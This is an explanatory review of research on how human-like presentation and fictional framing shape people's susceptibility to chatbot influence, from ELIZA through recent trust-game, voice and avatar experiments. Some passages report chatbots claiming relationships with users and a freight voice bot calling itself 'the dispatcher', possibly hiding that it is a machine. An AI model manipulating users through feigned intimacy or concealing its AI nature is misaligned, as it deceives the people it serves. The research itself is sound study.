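# How Realistic Interfaces and Human-Like Framing Change People's Susceptibility to AI Influence

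## Human-like presentation and the social response to machines

Human-like presentation is the set of design choices that make using software resemble dealing with a person. In conversational AI, these choices are applied to a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The model has no face, name or age of its own, but a company can give it all three, add a typing indicator, a voice and a life story, or cast it as a character in a game. Researchers have studied people's social reactions to machines since the 1960s. With chatbots, the practical question is how presentation affects susceptibility, meaning how far an AI changes a person's beliefs, attachment or behaviour.

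Take a user who writes that a brother has asked for a second loan. The model replies: "Don't lend him any more until he has paid back what he owes." In one product the sentence comes from "Maya, online now", in a messaging window, after a few seconds in which three dots pulse on the screen. In the other it comes from an innkeeper in a fantasy game, and the user has typed the question in the part of a travelling merchant. The model and the sentence are the same. The presentation differs in five components:

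| Component | Maya | The innkeeper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording and appearance | First name, photograph, casual messages, a pause before each reply | Drawn portrait, game text box, instant reply |
| Voice and body | Voice notes, perhaps a face on video | An animated figure, perhaps with a character voice |
| Relationship-building | Messages that recall last week's quarrel and mention a brother of Maya's own | The same greeting for every traveller |
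| Stated identity | A profile that leaves open whether Maya is a person | A title screen stating that an AI plays the characters |
| Fictional frame | None | The inn, the merchant and perhaps the brother belong to a story |

A human-like cue is a feature that suggests a person, such as a photograph or a pause. Interface realism is how closely an AI's look, sound, timing and manner resemble contact with a real person, and a fictional frame marks the AI's words as part of a story, role-play or game. Realism and fiction can vary independently. A fictional innkeeper with a warm, hesitant voice has more interface realism than a text-only Maya, and a company can print "Maya is an AI" on every screen without changing anything else. Comparing the two products as wholes would show whether presentation matters, but not which part of it had the effect. Experimenters therefore try to vary the components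 separately. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) did this with a chatbot's design cues and its sociability in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, a pair of experiments covering ten countries.

The outcomes also need to be kept separate. Belief is whether the user now thinks the loan is a mistake. Attachment is an emotional bond with the AI, which a researcher might measure by asking how sad the user would be if the conversations ended. Behaviour is whether the user lends the money. A user can be fond of Maya and still lend it, or refuse after advice from an innkeeper they forget within the hour. If the brother in the game is the merchant's, the user has no reason to apply the advice to any real loan.

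Anthropomorphism is a user's attribution of human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to a machine. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish it from the human-like cues that designers build in, which may prompt it. They also separate attributions of agency (planning, self-control) from attributions of experience (pain, pleasure, feeling). For example, a user can believe that Maya has sound judgement about money but no inner life.

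### ELIZA

The oldest evidence comes from ELIZA, a program with hardly any human-like cues. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built it in the mid-1960s to hold typed conversations in English. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) compared its method to that of a foreigner who catches only the first two words of "I am very unhappy these days" and, wishing to seem interested, asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days. ELIZA scanned a sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one and tried its templates until one fitted. For "It seems that you hate me", a template split the sentence into four pieces around "you" and "me". A second rule dropped the first piece, swapped the pronouns and added a stock phrase at the front to produce "What makes you think I hate you". When a sentence had no keyword, ELIZA replied "Please go on" or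 used a remark it had stored from something the user typed earlier. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2026), in *Inventing ELIZA*, argue from the recovered source code that the program was a more sophisticated platform than its popular image suggests, but the conversations that made it famous used rules of this kind.

Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask basic questions without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the speaker, as do the knowledge and insight the speaker then reads into the replies. He added that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

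ELIZA also had a fictional frame. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) reported that first-time users were told to imagine a problem that someone might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and stay in role throughout. When they broke role, the replies quickly got worse. In this respect ELIZA was closer to the innkeeper than to Maya, but people still confided in it.

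The best-known anecdote appears in the same paper. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, asked to try it, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. In 1967 he took this as a sign of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding, but by 1976, in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he took a darker view. In the introduction, part of which Grimm (2023) reads aloud in a podcast, he listed three things that had shocked him: psychiatrists thought the program could grow into automatic therapy, users became emotionally involved with it, and a belief spread that it had solved the problem of language understanding. When he suggested rigging the system so he could examine a night's conversations, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. He concluded that very short exposure to a simple program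 could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

The stories do not quite support that conclusion, because a person who asks for privacy need not believe that the machine is listening. The secretary's employer was in the room while a typewriter put her words on paper, and people who object to someone reading their diary do not suppose that the diary has a mind. The anecdotes do record intimate disclosure by at least one person whose belief about the machine was correct.

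The wider tendency is now called the ELIZA effect. David Berry's *The Limits of Computation* quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1995 definition: people read far more understanding into computer-assembled words than the program warrants. Weizenbaum expected the effect to have a limit, with users explaining away odd replies up to a point, after which their whole image of the partner may crumble. Freire and colleagues discuss a claim by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that this happens quickly with ELIZA but does not happen with large language models. Freire and colleagues reply that models can lose accuracy in long conversations, and that even consistent replies would not make the attribution correct. Susceptibility, though, depends on whether the impression lasts, and a program that rarely breaks it has more time to influence a user than ELIZA had.

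### Politeness to computers

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford University, tested this sort of observation in a series of experiments. Their thesis, "computers are social actors", holds that people automatically apply the rules of human interaction to machines. Reeves and Nass (1996) illustrated it with a telephone call. If one of them rang to ask how you liked their book, you would probably say that it was fine, but you might judge it less kindly if a stranger rang. They reported that people also answer more kindly when a computer asks about itself.

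They argued that human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, so people have no separate machinery for a device that praises them or asks a question. In their account, people automatically accept the device as social, and disbelief takes effort. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) described people as mindlessly applying social rules to computers and rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation of their results. On this view, a person can be polite to a computer without consciously believing that it has feelings. This thesis could weaken the case for worrying about Maya in particular, because if thin cues are enough to trigger the response, the innkeeper will trigger it too, and Maya's additional cues may add little.

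In the politeness experiment, which Nass and colleagues published in 1994, a text-only computer presented each of 30 Stanford undergraduates with 20 facts about American culture. The facts were supposedly chosen to suit what the student already knew, but everyone saw the same ones in the same order. The computer then set a 12-question test, told every student that 8 answers were right, and praised its own tutoring as it went through the answers. Students rated the session on adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "fair", ten of them on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room and ten on paper. To avoid suggesting a person, the experimenters gave the computer no picture or voice and had it refer to itself as "this computer". Even so, students who answered on the tutoring computer gave it an average of 5.6 on the study's index, against 4.5 from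 those who answered on the other computer. Their answers also varied less, as one would expect if they were telling white lies.

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the procedure at Radboud University with 132 participants, using the original scripts but leaving out the paper condition. Both groups' answers averaged 5.7 and did not differ in spread.

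Heyselaar concluded that people no longer treat a desktop computer as a social actor, but raised a problem with this interpretation. People now assume that devices share data, so participants in the next room may have thought that the first computer would receive their ratings. Ratings may therefore have been polite on both machines. The averages are compatible with this explanation, since 5.7 is close to the polite score from 1994 and well above the frank one, but a comparison between American students in the 1990s and Dutch students in the 2020s is weak evidence. The paper questionnaire would have helped, because participants would not have expected the computer to receive answers written on paper.

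### How large is an effect

Studies of persuasion often ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. Suppose that Maya's users move an average of 12 points towards "lending to relatives is a mistake" and the innkeeper's players move 10. The advice has then shifted opinion by 10 or 12 points, and the presentation accounts for 2. Headlines about persuasive AI usually report the total shift, which doesn't measure the effect of human-like presentation. An average shift of 10 points can also mean either that everyone moved 10 points or that one person in five moved 50 and the rest didn't move.

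Researchers compare studies that use different scales by dividing the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. The result is a standardised effect called Cohen's *d*. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A randomly chosen member of the higher group outscores a randomly chosen member of the lower group about 56% of the time at a *d* of 0.2 and about 71% of the time at 0.8, compared with 50% by chance. If opinions about lending have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 2-point gap between Maya and the innkeeper is a *d* of 0.08. An experimenter would need about 2,450 people in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably.

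The 1994 politeness effect works out to roughly 1.6 standard deviations, which is enormous for social psychology. The study's small size partly explains this. With ten people per group, a difference must exceed about 0.9 standard deviations to be significant on the usual test, so any significant effect in a study that small will be very large.

Heyselaar reported a *d* of −0.03, but failing to detect a difference does not prove that there is none. In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter and checks whether a 90% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) lies within those limits. With Heyselaar's group sizes of 74 and 58, that interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.26, which excludes a medium effect of 0.5, let alone one of 1.6, but not an effect of 0.2. The effect in 2022 was therefore much smaller than the original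 result, if it existed at all, but people could still be slightly polite towards desktop computers.

### Why people might respond socially at all

If the social response to machines is less automatic than Reeves and Nass believed, something else must determine when a chatbot evokes it, and Heyselaar proposes novelty. Students in the early 1990s knew computers as tools for e-mail and word processing, so a machine that tutored them and commented on its own performance was new. On this account, people would respond socially to chatbots for a while and then stop. Heyselaar cites a three-week study in which people's ratings of a chatbot's intimacy, believability and likability fell with each conversation. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) more cautiously argues that Reeves and Nass's thesis should continue to apply to chatbots, because they are still an emerging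 technology and transmit richer social cues than a desktop computer could. Those two reasons lead to opposite forecasts, since Maya's pull should weaken as people get used to chatbots if novelty drives the response, but strengthen as the products improve if the richness of the cues drives it. Heyselaar's experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a desktop computer in 2022 was no longer novel and, by design, never gave rich social cues.

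Another revision of the thesis keeps the automatic response but changes the habits behind it. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) summarises the idea that people who spend a lot of time with conversational machines may develop separate habits for dealing with them, which gradually replace the ones they learned from dealing with people. Frequent users would still respond socially, but not as they would to a person. Older evidence shows that people can respond differently to the two. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants worked harder to please and impress an interviewer labelled "human" than one labelled "computer", although a strictly automatic response should not have depended on the label.

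When people are polite to a computer, they seem to be responding to the computer itself rather than to its programmer. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave everyone an identical interaction but told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, which they should not have done if users had a programmer in mind all along. The 1994 experiment also supports this, since both of its computers had the same programmer and only one of them got the flattering ratings.

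In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three factors in the user explain anthropomorphism, which Nass and Moon had set aside. The first is knowledge. People understand human minds better than anything else, and a cue such as a first name brings that knowledge to mind. The second is the wish to predict and control one's surroundings, which makes people more inclined to attribute a mind to a device that behaves unpredictably. The third is the wish for company. A lonely user should therefore see more of a person in Maya than a user with a full social life does, even when both look at the same screen. Reeves and Nass expected the social response in everybody, but if Epley and his colleagues are right, an experiment that reports only the average reaction of a mixed group of adults may understate the effect on the people who respond most.

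Social presence is the feeling of being in contact with someone rather than operating something. The idea comes from 1970s research on telephones and video links. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (2026), an experiment with a health adviser disclosed as AI, uses the Stanford thesis to explain why cues provoke a social reaction, and treats social presence as the resulting sense of another party, which may in turn affect trust. On this account, a cue matters only to the extent that it raises social presence. Maya's "online now" status might raise it more than Maya's photograph, and a good voice might give an innkeeper more presence than either. The account is hard to test cleanly because researchers usually measure presence and trust in one questionnaire after the conversation, and participants who simply enjoyed the chat tend to score high on both.

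In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described a different kind of bond. Radio and television hosts chatted to their audience as if to a friend and seemed to leave room for a reply, an exchange Horton and Wohl called parasocial interaction. Over time it can lead to a parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond with a media figure or character who does not know or care about the person. One of their examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, a radio programme on which an anonymous woman addressed each listener as a sweetheart, and which drew thousands of letters with offers of marriage. Applied to AI, the idea predicts that attachment grows with repeated contact, even when users know the character is fictional, since audiences grow fond of characters they know to be invented. A player who visits the innkeeper every evening for a year could end up more attached than someone who spends ten minutes with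 Maya. Some philosophers would add that such a user is knowingly engaged in make-believe. The idea fits chatbots imperfectly because Horton and Wohl's performer could not answer the individual viewer, while a language model answers every message.

Unlike the accounts above, the uncanny valley hypothesis implies that greater human likeness does not mean greater influence when a machine already seems close to human. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed it in 1970 with a curve he sketched from observation, without measurements. On his curve, people warm to a robot as it becomes more human-like, until it is almost but not quite right. Their warmth then turns to revulsion and returns only when the likeness is complete. Movement makes the drop deeper. Later tests have given mixed results. Maya Mathur and David Reichling found a valley in 2016 when they asked people how much they liked the faces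 of 80 real robots. Other studies have found a steady rise, or discomfort only when features do not match, such as realistic eyes in an artificial face. If the hypothesis holds, a company that gives its text-only assistant Maya a nearly convincing video face could make users trust its advice less.

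## Names, faces and human-like wording in text chat

In a text chat, the human-like cues are the chatbot's name, picture, wording and reply timing. Designers generally expect these cues to increase trust. According to *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a framework for anthropomorphic design, a chatbot that says "I" and uses emotional language seems more credible and less risky, but users get angrier when it fails them. The cues would lead someone to follow Maya's advice about the loan only if they made Maya seem more human, that impression increased the user's trust, and the trust affected the decision. Experiments support the first step well, but the evidence for the other two is much weaker.

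### What makes a chatbot seem human

In the first of their two experiments, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, for four to five minutes in their own language. The topics were harmless, such as favourite foods. The researchers told everyone that the partner was a chatbot and instructed the model never to claim to be human or to have a body or emotions. Even so, almost 68% of participants rated it somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% rated it as conscious.

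The 75% comes from a form that asked about consciousness directly. The researchers also asked open questions about what had made the chatbot seem human or not. Fewer than 0.5% of participants mentioned consciousness, and mentions of morality or a soul were just as rare. Participants more often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32.1%), how well the chatbot understood their perspective (24.4%) and how fast it replied (22.5%). These figures combine reasons the chatbot seemed human with reasons it didn't, so the 22.5% would include anyone who said it replied too quickly to be human.

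The percentages are rough. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and when two researchers sorted a sample of 100 by hand, they often disagreed (their average agreement was 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But sorting errors can't plausibly explain a gap between 75% and less than 0.5%. It seems many people will call a chatbot conscious when asked about it on a form, even if they didn't think about it during the conversation.

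### Raising human-likeness on purpose

For the second experiment, the researchers turned the features that participants had mentioned into two sets of changes:

| | Low setting | High setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Robot emoji, neutral wording, fast and steady replies | Human emoji, a first name ("Alex" in English), informal wording with emojis, replies of varying speed and length |
| Sociability | Factual and task-oriented | Warm and empathetic, asks social follow-up questions, adapts to the user's style |

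Combining the settings gave four chatbots, all running on GPT-4o. The 2,400 participants came in equal numbers from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. About 600 people talked to each chatbot, and all of them knew it was an AI.

On a five-point scale from machine-like to human-like, the version with design and sociability both set high scored 0.386 points above the version with both set low (95% confidence interval 0.251 to 0.522). High design alone added 0.204 points and high sociability alone added 0.181. These sum to almost exactly the combined effect, so the two sets of cues seem to have worked independently.

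The combined effect is about a third of a standard deviation, which is modest for a manipulation that changed so much at once. One likely reason is that GPT-4o's default style is sociable, so even the plainest version probably seemed fairly human to many people. Ratings rose on seven of the ten attributes in the questionnaire but didn't change for intelligence, competence or consciousness.

### The trust game

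It costs nothing to tick a box saying that you trust a chatbot. The researchers therefore also had participants play a trust game, a standard exercise in experimental economics, for real money:

1. The participant receives 100 points, which convert into a cash bonus.
2. The participant sends the chatbot any number of these points and keeps the rest.
3. The researchers triple the points sent.
4. The chatbot decides how much of the tripled amount to return.
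5. The participant's bonus is whatever they kept plus whatever came back.

A participant who sends 40 points keeps 60, and the chatbot receives 120. The participant ends up with 120 points if the chatbot returns half and 60 if it returns nothing. Participants gain from sending points only if the chatbot returns more than a third of what it receives, so the number they send shows how far they are willing to depend on it.

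Participants sent almost the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (*d* = 0.002). An equivalence test showed that any difference was smaller than 0.20. With about 600 people per group, the 90% confidence interval was roughly −0.09 to 0.10, so the result is much stronger evidence of no effect than Heyselaar's null result on politeness. Self-reported trust didn't rise significantly in the full sample either.

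The cues did affect how much people wrote, with participants sending more messages to the most human-like version (*d* = 0.25). The chatbot also wrote more, although nobody had instructed it to, and the researchers suspect that it and the participants each prompted the other to do so. This result matters to companies, particularly because 76.2% of participants in the first experiment said they would prefer a more human-like AI. But sending more messages in a chat of a few minutes doesn't show that people became attached to the chatbot or would return the next day.

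Participants found the chatbot more human, but no more competent and no better aligned with their own goals. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues explain the result by arguing that participants therefore had no new reason to rely on it. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because none of the four versions was designed to be more competent than the others.

The game also measures trust in the AI's generosity specifically, because the researchers told participants that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points. A user could believe everything Maya says about lending to relatives and still not expect Maya to share any winnings. The chatbot also had not given advice on anything important. The researchers warn that the result might not hold for medical or financial advice, for emotional support in a crisis, or for a chatbot with a voice or a body.

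### Warmth and competence

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied both warmth and competence. They instructed a Gemini model to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of each, and each of 58 participants talked to all nine combinations. Another 57 did the same with two kinds of empathy, for a total of more than 2,000 interactions. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

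Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised the chatbot's perceived human-likeness by 1.31 points on a seven-point scale, while competence had no significant effect. Competence had a larger effect on trust, raising it by 2.31 points compared with 0.60 for warmth. Trust also rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed that it understood the user's state of mind. When it appeared to share the user's feelings, it seemed more human but no more trustworthy.

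In the warmth and competence group, ratings of the chatbot's human-likeness also varied with the topic of conversation, but trust did not differ significantly. People who discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle rated its human-likeness at 4.09 on average, compared with 3.32 for those who discussed biology or American history.

These results fit the idea that trust follows perceived competence, but the study's design partly explains the size of the competence effect. A model instructed to be minimally competent gives poor answers, so people can be expected to trust it less. Most of the increase (1.97 of the 2.31 points) came between the minimal and medium settings. Participants also encountered every version in turn, which makes differences easier to notice than they would be for someone who uses one product.

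Warmth raised trust slightly here, whereas Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no such effect. Almost all of the gain (0.54 of the 0.60 points) came between the minimal and medium warmth settings, so coldness may reduce trust more than extra friendliness increases it. The two results may therefore be compatible, since a factual, task-oriented GPT-4o probably wasn't cold enough to reduce trust noticeably.

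The participants were mostly young people from Los Angeles (average age about 21), and age may affect the response. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,530 American adults from four generations, using a system that called itself either "I" or "The system". Gen Z, then aged 18 to 26, differed from the older groups.

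### Name, photograph or wording

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, separately varied a chatbot's name, picture and writing style, three cues that products usually combine. Their 1,256 participants asked the chatbot how to invest their savings and received a specific recommendation. The chatbot was called "David" or a bot number, was shown with a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, and wrote in either a friendly style with small talk and pauses for thought or a procedural, machine-like style. Each participant saw one of the eight combinations.

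The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph added 0.20, which was borderline significant, and the name added a negligible 0.007. If this holds for other products, Maya's casual messages do more to make Maya seem human than the name on the profile.

None of the three cues significantly affected cognitive trust (confidence in the adviser's ability) or affective trust (emotional trust in its goodwill). Reani and colleagues still conclude that anthropomorphism increases trust, because participants who rated the chatbot as more human-like also trusted it more. The correlation was 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust.

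Those correlations don't show that seeming human causes trust, because enjoying the chat can raise both ratings, as it can with social presence. The friendly style raised human-likeness by 0.18 standard deviations, so even if the correlations were entirely causal, it would have raised trust by only 0.07 (0.18 × 0.39) to 0.10 (0.18 × 0.59) standard deviations. Even with 1,256 participants, an experiment would miss effects that small more often than not, so the lack of a direct effect on trust in this one is weak evidence about whether seeming human causes trust.

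The trust game is a better test because its cues raised human-likeness more, by about 0.32 standard deviations. On the same assumption, trust should have risen by between 0.13 and 0.19, but the upper limit of the confidence interval is about 0.10. The comparison is rough, since the game measures trust by points sent rather than questionnaire answers, but it suggests that much of the correlation between seeming human and being trusted isn't causal.

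*Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) tested models that write in African American English or queer slang and measured participants' general tendency to anthropomorphise. That tendency had a correlation of at most 0.15 with stated trust in the models and practically none with how much participants relied on them.

### When a chatbot claims a relationship

Some cues can make people like a chatbot less. In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had a language model write both sides of 2,240 short conversations. In most of them, the chatbot showed one of 13 companionship behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings, describing its own past or claiming a relationship with the user. First 628 Americans and then 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria read some of the conversations and rated the chatbots.

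On average, companionship behaviours slightly lowered both liking and cognitive trust in both samples. In the larger sample they also lowered affective trust and even perceived human-likeness. Claims of a relationship, as when a chatbot answers "Well, my darling, some believe it fosters critical thinking", had some of the clearest effects. Among the Americans, disclaimers reminding the user that the chatbot was an AI also reduced liking and cognitive trust.

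The raters were reading other people's conversations, so their ratings are limited evidence of how users react. An endearment from a chatbot after two messages is odd, especially to a bystander. They also found real excerpts from the companion app Replika less natural than the simulated conversations, although Replika users had thought the excerpts worth posting online. People who spend a month talking to a relationship-seeking AI may react quite differently from people who read a few lines of a transcript.

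### Differences between countries

The average effects in the trust game experiment may hide opposite reactions in Brazil and Japan. In Brazil, more human-like versions made participants more engaged, more eager to use the chatbot again, more likely to see it as a friend and, by their own account, more trusting. In Japan, when the chatbot had the human-like design but low sociability, participants were less eager to use it again, less likely to see it as a friend and less trusting.

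Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users' familiarity with human-like machines makes them quicker to notice when something seems off, as in the uncanny valley. The drop appeared in the version that combined emojis and informal wording with an impersonal manner, so the mismatch could also have caused it. Informal language from a stranger may simply have seemed rude.

Both explanations may be premature. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.40 but not the smaller effects typical of this field. The researchers call the country results exploratory and warn against drawing "definitive country-level conclusions". They estimated the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries, and about five of those 108 estimates would be significant by chance if the cues had no effect anywhere. They are less cautious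 in their abstract, where they state that design choices that build trust in one country may reduce it in another.

Countries seem to differ in how human they find the same chatbot. In the first experiment, the average rating was 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, compared with 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Some of this gap may reflect national differences in how people use rating scales. Anthis and colleagues likewise found that Nigerian raters gave chatbots higher scores than American raters did, but no significant difference between the four countries they studied in how people reacted to companionship behaviours. A country's average rating of chatbots therefore doesn't show how its people will respond to an added cue.

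### From trust to action

A cue can change people's trust without changing their behaviour. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked for about three minutes with one of eight chatbots raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. Each chatbot's wording was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

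Participants who trusted the chatbot one point more gave €0.97 more. But people trusted the pessimistic chatbots 0.22 points less and gave them slightly more. The difference in donations was tiny and only borderline significant, and the money wasn't real, so the result is not a good reason to use pessimistic chatbots for fundraising. It does show why designers can't use the correlation between trust and donations to predict the effect of changing the wording.

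*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a similar gap. Participants rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their donations didn't differ between the two, or from those of people who received no advice. Since neither kind of adviser had a measurable influence, the experiment can't show whether greater trust would strengthen advice that does influence people.

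The best evidence that wording affects behaviour comes from *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). In the study, 199 people answered six difficult factual questions, each with four possible answers. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question and was wrong half the time. Participants could search the web and earned a small bonus for accuracy. Some used a neutral chatbot, while the others used one that gave the same answers with emojis and emotional wording, opening with "Amazing question!" and ending with an offer to explore the topic further.

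When the chatbot was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that participants chose its answer (*p* = .030). Yazan and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. But the estimated effect was nearly as large when the chatbot was right (*p* = .057), so warmth may make people more agreeable in general rather than worse at spotting errors. Across all questions, the warm style did not significantly affect agreement or accuracy.

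This result needs replication because the study had 199 participants and measured several outcomes. The study is still closer to the case of Maya and the loan than the trust game is, because participants had to decide whether to accept what a chatbot told them. People may believe more of what a friendlier chatbot says even though they send it no more points.

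## Voice and a visible body

Names, photographs and friendly wording have not reliably made people trust a chatbot more, but a voice or a body might. Embodiment means giving an AI a visible body or face, usually with a voice, so it tends to change several things at once. If Maya moved from text messages to video calls, the user would hear a voice, see a face and speak instead of typing. Experiments that change only the voice are easier to interpret.

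### Adding a voice

In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans used a mock language model that gave its answers either as text alone or as text and speech. People who also heard the answers found the system more human-like and rated its information as more accurate. Presentation therefore affected belief, though only as measured by a rating.

A field experiment with truck drivers came closer to measuring action. YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads, uses a voice chatbot to call drivers, ask whether they still run a certain route and offer them a load. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to six versions of the call. Some versions contained interjections such as "well" and "super", some filler words such as "that, uh", and some opened by stating that the caller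 was an AI. The table compares each version with the plain call.

| Version of the call | Drivers who responded | Drivers who showed interest in the load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | About 85% | About 35% |
| Plain, with AI disclosure | −11.1 points | +0.8 points (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 points | +10.1 points |
| Fillers | +7.3 points | +19.7 points |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 points | +13.3 points |
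| Interjections and fillers, with AI disclosure | +1.8 points (not significant) | +15.0 points |

The paper's headline gains of about 5.6% to 26.9% for the human-sounding versions include call length as well as response and interest. The gains in response and interest are in percentage points, and so is the 11% loss from disclosure. With disclosure, about 74% of drivers responded instead of 85%.

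These are large effects for a few hesitations, but adding more human-like cues did not always help. The version with both interjections and fillers attracted 6.4 points less interest than the one with fillers alone, a significant difference.

Disclosure lost the company about one driver in nine, but it did not significantly reduce the number who showed interest in the load, so most of the drivers it put off would probably have declined anyway. *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, from UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school where Xu works, concludes that human-like speech helps about equally with or without disclosure. That is true of interest in the load but not of responses, since the human-sounding call's response rate was 5.5 points lower with disclosure than without it.

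The sample calls in Xu and colleagues' online appendix make the disclosure result harder to interpret. Without disclosure, the chatbot introduced itself as "the dispatcher", which is a human job, so many drivers may have taken it for a person. With disclosure, it introduced itself as an AI customer service agent and then, in its next turn, as the dispatcher. A driver who missed the first line could easily have been misled by the second. The hesitations may have worked partly by hiding the fact that the chatbot was a machine, and the experiment can't show how well they would work on someone who was certain it was.

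Xu and colleagues suggest that the hesitations increased trust, since drivers who heard them were also more likely to share information, such as their truck's location. In the sample calls, "that, uh" often comes just before the names of two cities, so a simpler possibility is that the pause gave drivers time to catch the route over a bad line.

Drivers who showed interest on the phone also may not have hauled the load. The researchers graded interest as high, medium or low, and only the version with fillers alone significantly increased high interest. The platform later adopted the human-sounding voice, and among 572 drivers it had called both before and after the change, response and interest were higher afterwards, but this comparison had no control group. The calls are also old, since the first version of the paper, *Chatbots in Logistics*, dates from December 2022. The sample calls repeat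 nearly the same lines with different routes.

A hesitant voice that suits a dispatcher might not suit a bank. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, draw on another field experiment with persuasive voice chatbots to argue that companies should match a voice to its social setting rather than look for one that works everywhere. If they are right, no single figure can describe how much a realistic voice adds to an AI's influence.

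### A whale, two celebrities and an unnamed woman

The drivers heard a voice but saw no face. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) added a picture. It randomly assigned 576 Americans to a text chatbot, no conversation at all, or one of four talking avatars: a beluga whale, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. Each avatar was a still image with a synthetic voice. The researchers made the images look more like animation than photography to avoid the uncanny valley.

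Participants talked with their avatar or typed to the chatbot for at least five minutes about sustainable consumption. All five agents had the same facts about plastic recycling and the carbon footprints of bottles, refill pouches and other packaging. Before and after the conversation, participants did an on-screen shopping task, choosing between two equally priced products in each of four categories (fruit, shampoo, snacks and soap). One product in each pair had less packaging, and the score was the number of times participants chose it, from 0 to 4.

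Even participants who had no conversation chose 0.57 more low-packaging products the second time, presumably because they had worked out what the task was about. The table shows how many more each of the other groups chose, adjusted for starting scores and personal characteristics, along with the agents' average credibility ratings.

| Agent | Extra choices straight after, compared with no conversation | Extra choices about two months later, compared with no conversation | Credibility (1 to 7) |
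| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beluga whale | 0.49 | 0.66 | 5.32 |
| Greta Thunberg | 0.61 | 0.45 (not significant) | 4.74 |
| Emma Watson | 0.48 | 0.29 (not significant) | 5.00 |
| Unnamed woman | 0.40 | 0.26 (not significant) | 4.69 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) | 4.69 |

In direct comparisons, each of the four avatars led to more low-packaging choices than the text chatbot immediately after the conversation (β = .398 to .604 extra choices per person). The smallest difference is equivalent to about two in five people switching one more product.

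The fairest comparison is between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot, because the researchers gave both an ordinary, neutral identity and parallel instructions. The whale and the two celebrities each had their own persuasive strategy. People followed the woman's lead on 0.398 more choices than the chatbot's (95% confidence interval 0.103 to 0.674). The woman and the chatbot had the same average credibility, so credibility can't explain the difference.

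The experiment can't show which part of the avatar made the difference, because people who got an avatar saw a picture, heard a voice and spoke instead of typing. People speak faster than they type, so they may also have discussed more in five minutes. The avatars also ran on a different platform from the chatbot.

Another surprising result is that a five-minute text conversation about packaging had no effect on a packaging task. The chatbot mostly invited people to reflect and, apart from one comparison with refills, gave figures only when asked. A more forceful text chatbot might have narrowed the gap.

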